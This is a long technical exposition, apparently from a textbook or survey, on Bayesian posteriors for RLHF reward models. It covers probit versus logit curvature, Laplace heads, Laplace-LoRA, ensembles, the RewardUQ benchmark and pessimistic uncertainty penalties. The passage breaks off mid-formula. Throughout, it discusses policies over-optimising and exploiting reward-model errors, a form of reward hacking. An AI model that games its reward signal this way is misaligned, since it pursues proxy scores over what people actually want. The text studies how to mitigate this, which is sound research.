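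Here cᵢ is the curvature of the training loss on label i, meaning its second derivative with respect to the margin. The larger cᵢ is, the more the label narrows the posterior in the direction of its feature difference, and a label with cᵢ near zero barely changes the width.

For the logit link, c = σ(d)(1 − σ(d)) whichever response wins. For the simplest probit link, c = λ(λ + m), where λ = φ(m)/Φ(m) and m is the winner's lead, which is negative if the lower-scoring response wins. The table puts both links on the scale used earlier by dividing the probit margin by 1.702.

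| Margin d | Logit, either outcome | Probit, favourite wins | Probit, upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.250 | 0.220 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.197 | 0.169 | 0.257 |
| 3 | 0.045 | 0.056 | 0.300 |
| 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0010 | 0.326 |

When the margin is 6 and the favourite wins, the label adds almost no curvature under either link. Matching the curvature from one label on an evenly matched pair would take about 100 such labels under logit and more than 200 under probit. If the underdog wins instead, the label adds about 130 times as much curvature under probit as under logit.

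The difference comes from the noisy margins. Under probit, if A was expected to win by a wide margin and lost, its noisy margin was negative but almost certainly close to zero, because Gaussian tails fall off so fast. The upset is nearly as informative as measuring the noisy margin directly. Under logit, the probability of an upset at a large margin d is close to e⁻ᵈ, and multiplying a Gaussian by an exponential shifts it without changing its width.

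Suppose the current belief about a margin is N(6, 1) and then A loses. The table gives the exact posteriors and those from the likelihood that assumes 1 per cent of labels are flipped at random.

| Likelihood | Mean after the upset | Variance after the upset |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 5.01 | 0.99 |
| Probit | 4.32 | 0.76 |
| Logit with 1% flips | 5.72 | 1.20 |
| Probit with 1% flips | 5.82 | 1.24 |

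Without flips, the upset reduces the posterior variance by 24 per cent under probit and 1 per cent under logit. Both losses are then convex, so even a surprising label can never widen a Gaussian belief. If the label was a misclick, the probit update moves the margin the wrong way and also reduces the uncertainty about it.

Allowing for flips reverses this. The upset could now be a slip or the result of a much smaller margin than expected, and the variance rises because both remain plausible. The probit and logit links also give nearly the same result.

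However, the exact formula no longer applies. Each label's likelihood is now a sum of two terms, so the posterior for n labels is a mixture of up to 2ⁿ unified skew-normals.

The difference between the links is much smaller before the outcome is known. Upsets at a margin of 6 are so rare under probit that the expected curvature is only 0.0010, compared with 0.0025 for logit. The two posteriors therefore have similar widths on clean data and differ mainly when confident predictions turn out wrong.

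### Gaussian processes as the limit of many features

Under a linear reward with Gaussian weights, the rewards of two responses with features z and z′ have prior covariance zᵀSz′. A Gaussian process specifies the covariance directly, through a function called a kernel that gives the covariance between the rewards of any two responses. Common kernels correspond to infinitely many features. With the squared-exponential kernel, similar responses have similar rewards, and the posterior for a response unlike any in the data stays close to the prior.

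In *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes*, Benavoli and Azzimonti (2026) illustrate this with a person's preferred room temperature. They simulate 19 comparisons between temperatures from 10 to 25 degrees, none involving 18 degrees, and assume for simplicity that the choices contain no noise. The resulting posterior does not determine whether the person prefers 20 degrees to 18. After 40 comparisons, the posterior probability that the person prefers 20 is close to 1, although none of the comparisons is between those two temperatures.

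With a probit link, the posterior is a skewed Gaussian process, the counterpart of Durante's result. Other links generally require approximation. Chu and Ghahramani introduced Gaussian-process preference learning in 2005, using a probit link and a Laplace approximation.

The standard calculations take time proportional to the cube of the number of training inputs and memory proportional to its square. For 100,000 inputs, the covariance matrix alone has 10 billion entries, or about 80 gigabytes. Larger problems require summarising the function by its values at a smaller number of chosen points. Simpson and Gurevych combine this with a variational method that processes a small batch of labels at a time, so the computation per step does not depend on the size of the dataset. They used numerical features of the text to predict which arguments people find convincing, with thousands of users and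 items, and improved on the best earlier results. The approximate posterior is Gaussian, so it leaves out the skewness of the exact one.

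## Putting posteriors on neural reward models and checking them

A reward model built from a language model can have billions of weights, far too many for the calculations above. But its last step is usually linear. The main network, or backbone, turns a prompt and response into a list of features z, and a final layer, or head, with weights θ computes the reward θᵀz. If we hold the backbone fixed, the linear theory applies directly to the head.

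### A Bayesian linear head

Give each of the head's weights an independent Gaussian prior with variance 1/λ. The Laplace approximation then gives θ a covariance of H⁻¹, where

H = λI + c₁w₁w₁ᵀ + … + cₙwₙwₙᵀ

As before, wᵢ is the winner's features minus the loser's, and cᵢ is the curvature of the loss on label i. The variance of one response's reward is

Var(r) = zᵀH⁻¹z

In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) explain that they compute H only for the head because H for the whole network would be too large to store and might not give a valid covariance. Their head has about 512 weights, so they can compute H exactly, with 262,144 entries. A head with 4,096 features would need about 17 million entries, or 67 megabytes. Once H has been inverted, scoring a new response takes one extra matrix multiplication.

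The posterior covers only the head. If the backbone gives an unfamiliar response similar features to a familiar one, the variance will be small for both.

### Dropping the curvature weights

*RewardUQ* includes a Bayesian linear head but sets every cᵢ to 1. This shortcut comes from work on choosing which pairs to label next, where it saves a lot of computation because each new comparison just adds one term to H. The true curvatures all change whenever θ does, so using them would mean recomputing every term.

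The shortcut also makes the covariance independent of the labels. Reversing a label turns wᵢ into −wᵢ, which leaves wᵢwᵢᵀ unchanged. With the features and λ fixed, the covariance therefore depends only on which pairs people compared, so random labels would give the same uncertainty as careful judgements. Replacing the logit link with a probit link would change the fitted rewards but not their variances. Mean-field variational Bayes for probit gives the same covariance.

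Under the logit link, cᵢ is never above 0.25, so setting it to 1 gives each label at least four times its proper weight. Suppose 100 people compare the same two responses and the prior is almost flat. If they split 50–50, the proper Laplace standard deviation of the margin is 0.20. If they split 95–5, it is 0.46, because a lopsided split determines the margin less precisely. Setting cᵢ to 1 gives 0.10 in both cases.

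Rescaling all the standard deviations would not correct this error, because it varies with the margin. The shortcut overstates a label's curvature by a factor of 4 at a margin of zero, 22 at a margin of 3 and about 400 at a margin of 6.

The formulas in *RewardUQ* also use λ on two different scales. The fitted weights minimise the average loss per comparison plus λ‖θ‖²/2, which implies a prior precision of λ times the number of comparisons, but H includes only λ. With 62,000 comparisons and λ = 0.01, a weight's prior standard deviation is 0.04 in the fit and 10 in the covariance. As written, the covariance formula greatly overstates the uncertainty in directions the comparisons give no information about.

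### A posterior over adapter weights

Developers often fine-tune a language model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps each original weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2023) puts a posterior on these added weights. Its method, Laplace-LoRA, starts from an ordinary fine-tuned model and leaves its weights unchanged.

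The reward is not linear in the adapter weights, so the method replaces the network with its tangent at the fitted weights θ̂:

r(θ) ≈ r(θ̂) + gᵀ(θ − θ̂)

Here g is the gradient of the reward with respect to the adapter weights, and it plays the part that z played for the linear head. If the weights have posterior covariance Σ, the variance of the reward is

Var(r) = gᵀΣg, where Σ = (F + λI)⁻¹

F is the Fisher information, the curvature averaged over the labels the model itself predicts. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026), a benchmark of such methods, uses the same construction.

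The adapters for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 have about 6 million weights, so a full F would have about 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues ignore correlations between layers and approximate each layer's block by combining two smaller matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. One of these can still be as large as 4,096 by 4,096, so they store it in compressed form. The method added about 1 to 5 per cent to the memory needed for fine-tuning, and they estimate about 1 per cent extra time for a single pass. Each new response also needs its own gradient, which requires a backward pass through the network.

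Under a probit link, an upset contributes much more curvature than an expected result. But a probit version of Laplace-LoRA would use the Fisher information, which averages the curvature over both outcomes, so at a given margin an upset would narrow the posterior no more than an expected result.

Yang and colleagues tested the method on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions rather than rewards. On a small set of questions about what a pronoun refers to, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy was 31 percentage points after ordinary fine-tuning. A posterior on the output layer's adapters reduced it to 23 points, and one on all the adapters reduced it to 2. Both results used a prior variance chosen from the training data alone. When the team tuned the variance on held-out questions instead, the gaps were 12 points for the output layer and 8 for all the adapters. With the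 same tuning on a larger set of pronoun questions, the output layer alone did slightly better. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's outputs by a single fitted number and involves no posterior, left gaps of 13 points on the small set and 6 on the larger one. Much of the improvement on familiar questions therefore came from correcting the overall scale of the outputs.

Unfamiliar questions are a better test of epistemic uncertainty. A model fine-tuned on elementary science questions had a gap of 35 points on law questions. The output-layer posterior barely changed this gap. The full version reduced it to 25 points, but the model was still badly overconfident.

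*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to a 70-million-parameter reward model with a logit link and used the variances to penalise responses in best-of-n sampling.

### Ensembles as a rough substitute

An ensemble is a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting weights. The models should agree where the data determine the reward, but elsewhere they can disagree because of their different starting weights. The average of their rewards serves as the estimate, and the spread as its uncertainty.

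This spread resembles a posterior standard deviation but need not equal it. Suppose each member draws a starting value for a margin from N(0, 1), then fits the same 99 measurements, each with noise variance 1, under a penalty for moving away from its starting value. With the penalty weight set to match the prior, the members' standard deviation is 0.01, while the correct posterior standard deviation is 0.10. With no measurements, both would be 1. The members' spread is too small because they all fit the same noise, so it leaves out the error that the noise causes. Adding independent noise to each member's measurements would correct this.

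A small ensemble also gives an imprecise estimate of how much rewards vary between members. If the members' rewards are roughly Gaussian, the estimated standard deviation is typically off by about 27 per cent with 8 members and 16 per cent with 20.

The table compares the formulas and computational requirements, including those of the ensembles in *RewardUQ*. That paper's dropout method trains one language model with DPO, then scores each response repeatedly while randomly switching off some of the final features.

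| Method | Variance of one reward | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Bayesian linear head | zᵀH⁻¹z | One matrix for the head, and one multiplication per response |
| Laplace-LoRA | gᵀΣg | One pass over the training data, and one gradient per response |
| Ensemble of 20 small networks on frozen features | Sample variance of 20 rewards | Training 20 small networks, but one backbone pass per response |
| Ensemble of 8 LoRA adapters | Sample variance of 8 rewards | Training 8 adapters, and 8 full passes per response |
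| Dropout with DPO | Sample variance of 20 rewards | Fine-tuning a language model, and 20 passes through its output layer |

Yang and colleagues also combined the two approaches by giving each of n ensemble members a Laplace variance Λᵢ. They treated the members as independent, so the variance of the average reward is (Λ₁ + … + Λₙ)/n². This formula does not account for disagreement between the members. If four members each have a variance of 1 and give rewards of −3, −1, 1 and 3, the result is 0.25, the same as if all four gave a reward of zero. Treating the members as four equally plausible models would give a variance of 6.

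### The variance of a reward and the variance of a margin

Every formula in the table gives the variance of one response's reward, but comparisons determine only differences between rewards. The quantity that the data do constrain is the variance of a margin. For a linear head, it is

Var(r − r′) = (z − z′)ᵀH⁻¹(z − z′) = zᵀH⁻¹z + z′ᵀH⁻¹z′ − 2zᵀH⁻¹z′

The last term is the covariance between the two rewards, and it can cancel almost all of the other terms. Suppose one feature measures how hard the prompt is and another records whether a response cites a source. The first has the same value for both responses to a prompt. The prior precision is 1, and 99 comparisons, each with c = 1, have paired a response that cites a source with one that doesn't. The first feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight keeps its prior variance of 1, while the variance of the second weight falls to 0.01.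 The table gives standard deviations under three ways of coding the same two responses.

| Features of A | Features of B | Reward of A | Reward of B | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (3, 0) | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.10 |
| (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| (0, ½) | (0, −½) | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

All three codings predict the same choices with the same confidence, but they give different uncertainties for each reward and even differ on whether A is more uncertain than B. No label could resolve this, because these uncertainties depend on an arbitrary zero point for each prompt. Laplace-LoRA has the same problem, and replacing g with the difference between the two responses' gradients fixes it.

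A margin needs a second response as a reference. Cercola and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by using the variance of the probability that one response beats another. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares each response with the average of a group of responses to the same prompt. The standard deviation of the difference in reward is √((h − h̄)ᵀH⁻¹(h − h̄)), where h is the response's feature vector and h̄ is the group average. This suits training algorithms that use only the difference between a reward and its group's average.

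Ensembles have the same problem in a more visible form. If one member gives two responses rewards of 5 and 4 and another gives them −3 and −4, the members agree perfectly about the margin but appear to disagree strongly about each reward. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) points out that such offsets make the median or minimum across members meaningless, and adds a term to the training loss that pulls the sum of each pair's rewards towards zero. RewardUQ uses the same centring term for its ensembles:

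(γ/n) Σ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))²

where y⁺ and y⁻ are the preferred and rejected responses in each of the n training pairs. In the example, centring would move both members' rewards to about 0.5 and −0.5, and the apparent disagreement would vanish. RewardUQ calls the term crucial, although its own search for the best settings chose γ = 0 for the small-network ensemble on three of ten starting models. The term also acts only on training pairs, so members may still choose different offsets for an unfamiliar prompt.

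Reported spreads are hard to interpret unless they are for differences in reward between responses. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) trained ten reward models independently and found a median variance above 3.81 for the preferred responses in every dataset. Some of that variance could come from offsets that don't affect any choice, but the paper also measures the spread of the differences between preferred and rejected responses.

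### A posterior inferred from a few examples

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, leave the weights without a posterior and train a network to output one directly. The input contains N example comparisons that illustrate what a user prefers, followed by the response to score. For each response the network returns a utility u and an evidence score s. The probability that A beats B then has a Beta distribution, a flexible distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with mean μ and concentration τ:

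μ = σ(u_A − u_B)
τ = softplus(s_A) + softplus(s_B) + 1

The softplus function, log(1 + eˢ), keeps each contribution positive. A larger τ means a narrower distribution, with variance μ(1 − μ)/(τ + 1).

The training loss is lower for distributions that favour the recorded choice, and it includes a penalty of λ/N times the KL divergence from a uniform prior, where N is the number of example comparisons. Hong and colleagues prove that Beta(1 + N/λ, 1) minimises this loss for a single comparison considered alone. At their preferred setting of λ = 0.1, each example counts as much as ten direct votes on the target pair, though it may concern a different prompt. With eight examples, the mean is 98.8 per cent and the concentration is 82.

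The concentration depends on N and λ but not on what the examples contain. When labellers disagree and a share p of them prefer A, the same algebra gives Beta(1 + pN/λ, 1 + (1 − p)N/λ) as the best distribution. Its mean moves towards p, but its concentration is still 2 + N/λ. A trained network may depart from this target, but the target itself does not lower τ when the responses are unfamiliar or the examples are irrelevant.

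Hong and colleagues present the result as a safeguard against over-optimisation because it keeps the fitted probability below 1. That limits overconfidence on training pairs, but it does not necessarily stop a policy from finding responses that the reward model scores incorrectly.

The experiments mainly tested the mean. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, accuracy rose from 60.5 per cent with one example to 70.8 with 64, while a conventional Bradley-Terry model scored 70.2 with none. The network also handled mixed labels fairly well. With 64 examples, some of them with reversed labels, the share of new pairs on which it followed the reversed preference differed from the share of reversed examples by about 8 percentage points on average. In a separate comparison with 32 examples, removing the KL penalty raised this error from 10 points to 25, so the penalty improved the mean. None of these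 tests checked whether τ was smaller where the model had less information.

For reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, the team used softplus(s) × u as the reward. The trained policy solved 53.8 per cent of a standard problem set, compared with 51.4 per cent for a Bradley-Terry reward and 50.4 per cent for a program that checked answers. When λ was 0.5, however, it solved only 50.2 per cent. The formula, which Hong and colleagues call a heuristic, also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the utility scale. Suppose two responses have utilities of 1 and 0 and evidence terms of 1 and 2, so their rewards are 1 and 0. Adding 5 to both utilities leaves μ unchanged but makes the rewards 6 and 10, which reverses their order.

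### How RewardUQ compared the methods

*RewardUQ* (February 2026) tested four of the methods in the table, all except Laplace-LoRA, with the same procedure. Some of the starting models were general-purpose Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The others were Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, which are Qwen3 models already trained as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The paper tested the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method only on models with up to 4 billion parameters because both need a lot of compute.

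The training sets were UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), Skywork (77,000) and the Tulu 3 preference data (273,000). The team chose each method's settings on UltraFeedback and evaluated the results on RewardBench.

Each method gives a response an interval of its estimated reward plus or minus β times its standard deviation. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals for the two responses do not overlap. The main ranking score combines the accuracy a with the shares of all comparisons that are confident and true (CT) or confident and false (CF):

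Score = CT / (a + 0.2(1 − a)) − CF / ((1 − a) + 0.2a)

A model that is right 80 per cent of the time, with CT at 50 per cent and CF at 5 per cent, scores 0.46. If it reported no uncertainty, every prediction would count as confident and the score would fall to 0.40. But a model that is right 90 per cent of the time and reports no uncertainty scores 0.62, so a more accurate model can outscore one with useful intervals.

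RewardUQ also measured calibration in two ways. Expected calibration error is the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual frequencies. Expected bound calibration error is the average amount by which actual frequencies fall outside the predicted bounds. It penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so a model that always gave bounds of 0 and 100 per cent would score perfectly.

The Bayesian linear head had the best ranking score in most settings but did worse than the ensemble of small networks when trained on UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model had the largest effects, though the gains from size diminished. The two methods with frozen features improved greatly when they started from Skywork models. When they started from plain Qwen3, they did worse than the LoRA ensemble and the dropout method, which can adapt the features.

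The Skywork models did better partly because they picked the preferred response more often. Their correct predictions were also more confident. However, the head's posterior treats the features as certain, so it leaves out any uncertainty about them that remains after those 26 million comparisons.

Calibration differed little between methods. For the 0.6- and 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 models trained on UltraFeedback, the expected calibration error was below 0.10 and the bound error below 0.01. The clearest failure was the sharp rise in bound error for the ensemble of small networks on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

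These results are weaker evidence about the posteriors themselves than the ranking might suggest. RewardUQ used β = 2 for the ensemble of small networks and the dropout method but β = 0.5 for the linear head. For a Gaussian posterior, those intervals would contain the true reward 95 and 38 per cent of the time respectively. The intervals also describe single rewards rather than margins. In the first coding of the earlier example, the linear head's intervals would extend 1.5 either side of each reward, so a margin of 1 would count as unconfident even though it is ten standard deviations from zero. RewardUQ builds its bounds on choice probabilities from the same intervals, so these bounds also ignore covariance. They are never narrower than bounds built from the margin's own standard deviation with the same β. The linear head led in most settings even with these handicaps, and the study did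 not test whether restoring the curvature weights or using margin variances would have improved it.

RewardUQ did not test over-optimisation. It left out reinforcement learning so that the details of policy training would not obscure the quality of the uncertainty estimates. RewardBench consists of fixed pairs of responses, not responses optimised for high scores through best-of-n sampling or policy training.

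## How a posterior becomes a penalty on uncertain rewards

Best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning need one number for each response, but a posterior gives two, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. Developers can use the mean alone or subtract a penalty for uncertainty. If the posterior is correct and the aim is the highest average reward, the mean alone is enough, so a penalty needs further justification.

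### The optimiser's curse

Suppose the true rewards of 100 responses follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and we estimate each one with independent noise of variance 1. The highest estimate is 3.55 on average, but the true reward of that response is only 1.77 on average. Each estimate is unbiased, but picking the highest one favours responses whose noise happened to be positive.

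Smith and Winkler (2006) analysed this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. If three options are equally good and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option's true value is on average 0.85 below its estimate. For 30 options the shortfall is about 2, according to the online essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The shortfall is smaller when one option is clearly better, but the original paper overstated the reduction. For three options whose true values are one noise standard deviation apart, Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the shortfall from 0.22 to 0.54.

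One remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior and use the posterior mean. In the example with 100 responses, the estimates have a variance of 2, and half of that variance comes from real differences between responses, so the posterior mean is half the estimate. The chosen response's estimate averages 3.55, so its posterior mean averages 1.77, which equals its average true reward.

If the prior is right, the winner needs no further deduction for having been the highest of 100. Senn (2008) explains why in *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s*. He simulated groups of ten drug treatments with a noise variance of 4, for which the posterior mean is a fifth of the estimate. The true effect rose by 0.19 for each unit of the estimate among treatments picked at random, and by 0.20 among those picked as the best of their ten.

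The prior must also describe how the candidates are related. In another of Senn's examples, the noise variance is 0.5, the top estimate is 3 and the others average 1. The posterior mean for the top candidate is 2 if the true values are independent, but about 1 if all 100 candidates are known to have the same true value. The true values of responses to the same prompt may well be related, so the right forecast for the response with the top estimate can depend on the other estimates.

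### When shrinkage changes the choice

Halving every estimate leaves their order unchanged, so in the example with 100 responses the posterior mean corrects the forecast but selects the same response. Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, separate these two problems for companies that test several versions of a product. The forecast error is the chosen option's estimate minus its true value, and the regret is the best option's true value minus the chosen option's. In our example, the best of the 100 responses has a true reward of 2.51 on average. Using posterior means removes the forecast error of 1.77 but leaves the regret at 0.73.

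Shrinkage can change the choice when some estimates are noisier than others. If true values have variance τ² and an estimate has noise variance s², the estimate keeps this fraction of its distance from the prior mean:

τ² / (τ² + s²)

*SAGE* (2026), which describes an automated method for improving prompts, applies this formula to its own results. The true gains had an estimated standard deviation of 1.88 percentage points, and the average standard error was 3.05 points. With that standard error, the formula shrinks a result's distance from the average gain to 28 per cent of its original size, compared with 78 per cent if the standard error were 1 point.

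A reader's comment on the online essay gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One holds 50 coins and is labelled correctly. The other nine hold 45 each, but each of their labels is off by the difference between two rolls of a 20-sided die. The highest of these nine labels is 60, so anyone who picks the box with the highest label gets 45 coins.

Accounting for unequal noise can greatly increase the true reward of the chosen response. Suppose 50 of our 100 responses have a noise variance of 0.25 and the other 50 have a variance of 4. The response with the highest raw estimate nearly always comes from the noisier group, and its true reward averages about 1.0. Choosing by posterior mean nearly always picks from the less noisy group and raises that average to about 2.0.

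Shrinkage pulls a noisy estimate towards the prior mean, so it raises estimates that are below that mean, whereas an uncertainty penalty lowers every uncertain reward. Fitting a reward model with a Gaussian prior already shrinks its rewards, at least where the posterior's peak is close to its mean, so an uncertainty penalty is a deduction on top of that shrinkage.

If a score is a correct posterior mean, responses that score 3 have an average true reward of 3, and responses that score 4 have an average of 4. Raising n in best-of-n sampling would then raise the true reward on average, although an individual reward model could still, by chance, favour worse responses. Gao and colleagues repeatedly found that over-optimisation lowered the gold reward, which suggests that their proxy scores were not correct posterior means. This is unsurprising because standard training does not compute a posterior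 mean.

### Reasons to go below the posterior mean

One reason for a penalty is risk aversion. If a bad outcome means a wrong dose, a medical answer with a certain reward of 1 may be preferable to one that is equally likely to have a reward of 4 or −1, even though the second has a higher mean. This argument depends on whether errors are shared across answers. If a system answers 10,000 prompts and each reward has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.2, the error in the average reward has a standard deviation of 0.012. But if one mistaken belief, such as that longer answers are always better, causes all the errors, the average reward is as uncertain as the reward for a single answer.

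Another reason to penalise uncertainty is that the model may be wrong. Suppose true rewards have variance 1 but the model's prior has variance 4, so it shrinks noisy estimates too little. Response A has an estimated reward of 2 with noise variance 0.25, and response B has an estimate of 4 with noise variance 4. The correct posterior means are 1.6 for A and 0.8 for B, but the model computes 1.9 and 2.0 and so ranks B higher. Subtracting half of each posterior standard deviation gives 1.6 and 1.3, which puts A first again. The penalty helps here because the model still assigns a larger σ to B, the poorly measured response, which a badly wrong posterior might not do.

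The third reason is to limit how much reward we can lose by not choosing the best response. Suppose every true reward is within kσ of its posterior mean μ, and we choose the response with the highest lower bound, μ − kσ. The chosen response's true reward is at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best response's lower bound. The best response's true reward is at most 2kσ above its lower bound. We therefore lose at most 2k times the best response's standard deviation, however uncertain the other responses are. If we choose by the mean instead, the limit is k times the sum of the best and chosen responses' standard deviations, which could be large because the chosen response might be very uncertain.

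For this guarantee to hold with 95 per cent probability, k has to be about 3.5 for 100 responses with Gaussian posteriors, compared with 1.96 for one response. The guarantee is also most useful when the data cover the best response well, as in the result by Zhu and colleagues on pessimism. In *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021) prove that optimistic, neutral and pessimistic rules for choosing among a finite set of options from a fixed dataset are all optimal by the usual measure, the worst loss over all possible problems. To justify pessimism, they had to add a criterion that accounts for how hard it is to predict the best option's value in each problem.

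### The standard penalties

Yang and colleagues tested two penalties with their Laplace posteriors. Each has a weight k that the developer chooses:

Standard deviation penalty: μ − kσ
Variance penalty: μ − kσ²

With a Gaussian posterior, subtracting kσ from the mean reward gives a quantile of the reward, the 16th percentile at k = 1 and the 5th at k = 1.64. For the same k, the variance penalty kσ² is smaller than kσ when σ is below 1 and larger when σ is above 1.

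*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) compares three ways of combining the rewards r₁, …, r_K from an ensemble: the average, the average minus a multiple of the variance, and the lowest reward. If one of five members overrates a response by 10, the average rises by 2, so a policy can still exploit that member's mistake. Using the lowest reward prevents this as long as at least one member does not overrate the response.

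Coste and colleagues count it as an advantage that the lowest-reward rule has no weight to tune. But adding members to the ensemble has a similar effect to increasing a weight, because it makes the rule more cautious even if the spread of the members' rewards stays the same. If those rewards behave like independent draws from a Gaussian, the lowest is on average 0.85 standard deviations below the mean for three members, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten.

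### An adversary that pays to change the posterior

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive these ensemble rules from one formula. Let p be the posterior for the reward of a single response. An imaginary adversary replaces p with another distribution Q to make the reward as low as possible, but pays β for each nat of KL divergence between Q and p. The response's score is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

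score = min over Q of { E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) }

To solve this, let C be the average of exp(−r/β) under p, and let Q* be the distribution p(r)·exp(−r/β)/C, which gives more weight to low rewards. Writing out the KL divergence from Q to Q* and rearranging gives, for any Q,

E_Q[r] + β·KL(Q‖p) = β·KL(Q‖Q*) − β log C

A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are the same, so the adversary's best choice is Q*. The score is therefore

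−β log E[exp(−r/β)]

For a Gaussian posterior, the average of exp(−r/β) is exp(−μ/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the score becomes

μ − σ²/(2β)

In this case the adversary shifts the bell curve down by σ²/β without changing its width. The adversary's penalty for the shift is σ²/(2β), which offsets half of the reduction. A risk-averse person whose satisfaction with a reward r is −exp(−r/β) would rank uncertain rewards by the same score.

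The Gaussian score is a variance penalty with k = 1/(2β). A larger β penalises the adversary more for changing the posterior, so the score approaches the mean as β grows. As β approaches zero, the adversary can put all the weight on the lowest possible reward, which for an ensemble is the lowest member's. The three rules that Coste and colleagues tested thus correspond to different values of β, and the variance penalty also assumes a Gaussian posterior.

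Hahami and colleagues suggest reusing the β from the KL penalty on the policy, which would leave no extra weight to tune. This also solves the units problem from the earlier comparison of links. Because β is in units of reward, converting a probit model's rewards to logit units multiplies μ, σ, β and the penalty by the same factor, so the rankings stay the same.

However, the derivation doesn't require the two values of β to be equal. One limits how far the policy moves from its starting model, and the other limits how wrong the posterior might be. Hahami and colleagues say they tie them for simplicity, and that the adversary's β could be any multiple of the policy's. Tying them can make k extreme in practice. Coste and colleagues used a KL weight of 0.01 in most of their main reinforcement learning runs, which would imply k = 50. For best-of-n sampling, they preferred a weight of 0.5 on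 the uncertainty penalty.

The Gaussian formula can also penalise a response far too heavily when the ensemble is split. Suppose eight of ten members give a response a reward of 3 and two give it −1. At β = 0.25, the exact formula gives −0.6, but the Gaussian version gives −3.5, well below the lowest member. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the Gaussian version as the default for small ensembles, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low reward and a few members give little information about the shape of the distribution beyond its mean and variance. Their paper reports no experiments, so it does not show whether the tied weight works better than a tuned one.

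### The same posterior can give a bonus

The posterior itself does not require caution. Hahami and colleagues derive a second formula by treating exp(r/β) as proportional to the probability that a response is a success. When the reward is known, this gives the usual best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β). When the reward is uncertain, they average exp(r/β) over the posterior, and the reward that would produce the same policy is

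β log E[exp(r/β)]

For a Gaussian posterior, this equals μ + σ²/(2β), where the bonus σ²/(2β) is as large as the earlier penalty. The bonus arises because the exponential function gives high rewards disproportionate weight. For example, if a reward is equally likely to be 0 or 2 and β is 1, the mean is 1, this formula gives 1.43, and the adversary's formula gives 0.57.

The bonus comes from averaging exp(r/β). Averaging the reward itself gives neither a bonus nor a penalty. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026) point out in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that a policy's expected reward is linear in the rewards, so only each response's mean reward affects it. Subtracting a KL penalty does not change this, because the KL penalty does not depend on the rewards. A developer can therefore justify using μ, μ + σ²/(2β) or μ − σ²/(2β)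 with the same Gaussian posterior, depending on what they want to optimise.

### Choosing between two responses

Suppose the reward for response A has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2.0 and standard deviation 0.5, and the reward for response B has a Gaussian posterior with mean 2.6 and standard deviation 1.2. The table gives the two responses' scores under different rules.

| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
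|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 2.00 | 2.60 | B |
| Mean minus one standard deviation | 1.50 | 1.40 | A |
| Lowest of five independent draws, on average | 1.42 | 1.20 | A |
| KL adversary, β = 0.5 | 1.75 | 1.16 | A |
| KL adversary, β = 5 | 1.98 | 2.46 | B |
| Average of exp(r/β), β = 0.5 | 2.25 | 4.04 | B |

The preferred response changes at β = 0.99 with the KL adversary and at k = 0.86 with the standard deviation penalty. With an ensemble of three, the lowest reward would average 1.58 for both responses. The choice between them therefore depends on a setting that the posterior does not determine.

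In reinforcement learning, a tied β affects the policy twice, through the size of the penalty and through how far the policy moves from its starting model. The penalty in the policy's exponent is therefore σ²/(2β²), so halving β makes it four times as large. If A and B start out equally probable and β is 0.5, training on the means gives B a probability of 77 per cent, and training on the penalised scores gives it 24 per cent. At β = 5, the probabilities are 53 and 52 per cent, because the policy barely moves from its starting model in either case.

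### Worst cases for a whole policy

The penalties above use a separate worst case for each response, but these worst cases might contradict one another. Suppose a reward model's posterior is uncertain about whether people like a formal tone. The rewards for a formal answer to one prompt and an informal answer to another are then both uncertain, but no single preference about formality could make both answers bad.

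Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, therefore let the adversary choose only one set of weights for the reward model's final layer, which applies to every response. Let v be the average features of the policy's responses minus those of a set of reference responses, such as good answers written by people. If the fitted weights are θ̂, the policy's worst-case advantage over the references is

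θ̂ᵀv − b√(vᵀM⁻¹v)

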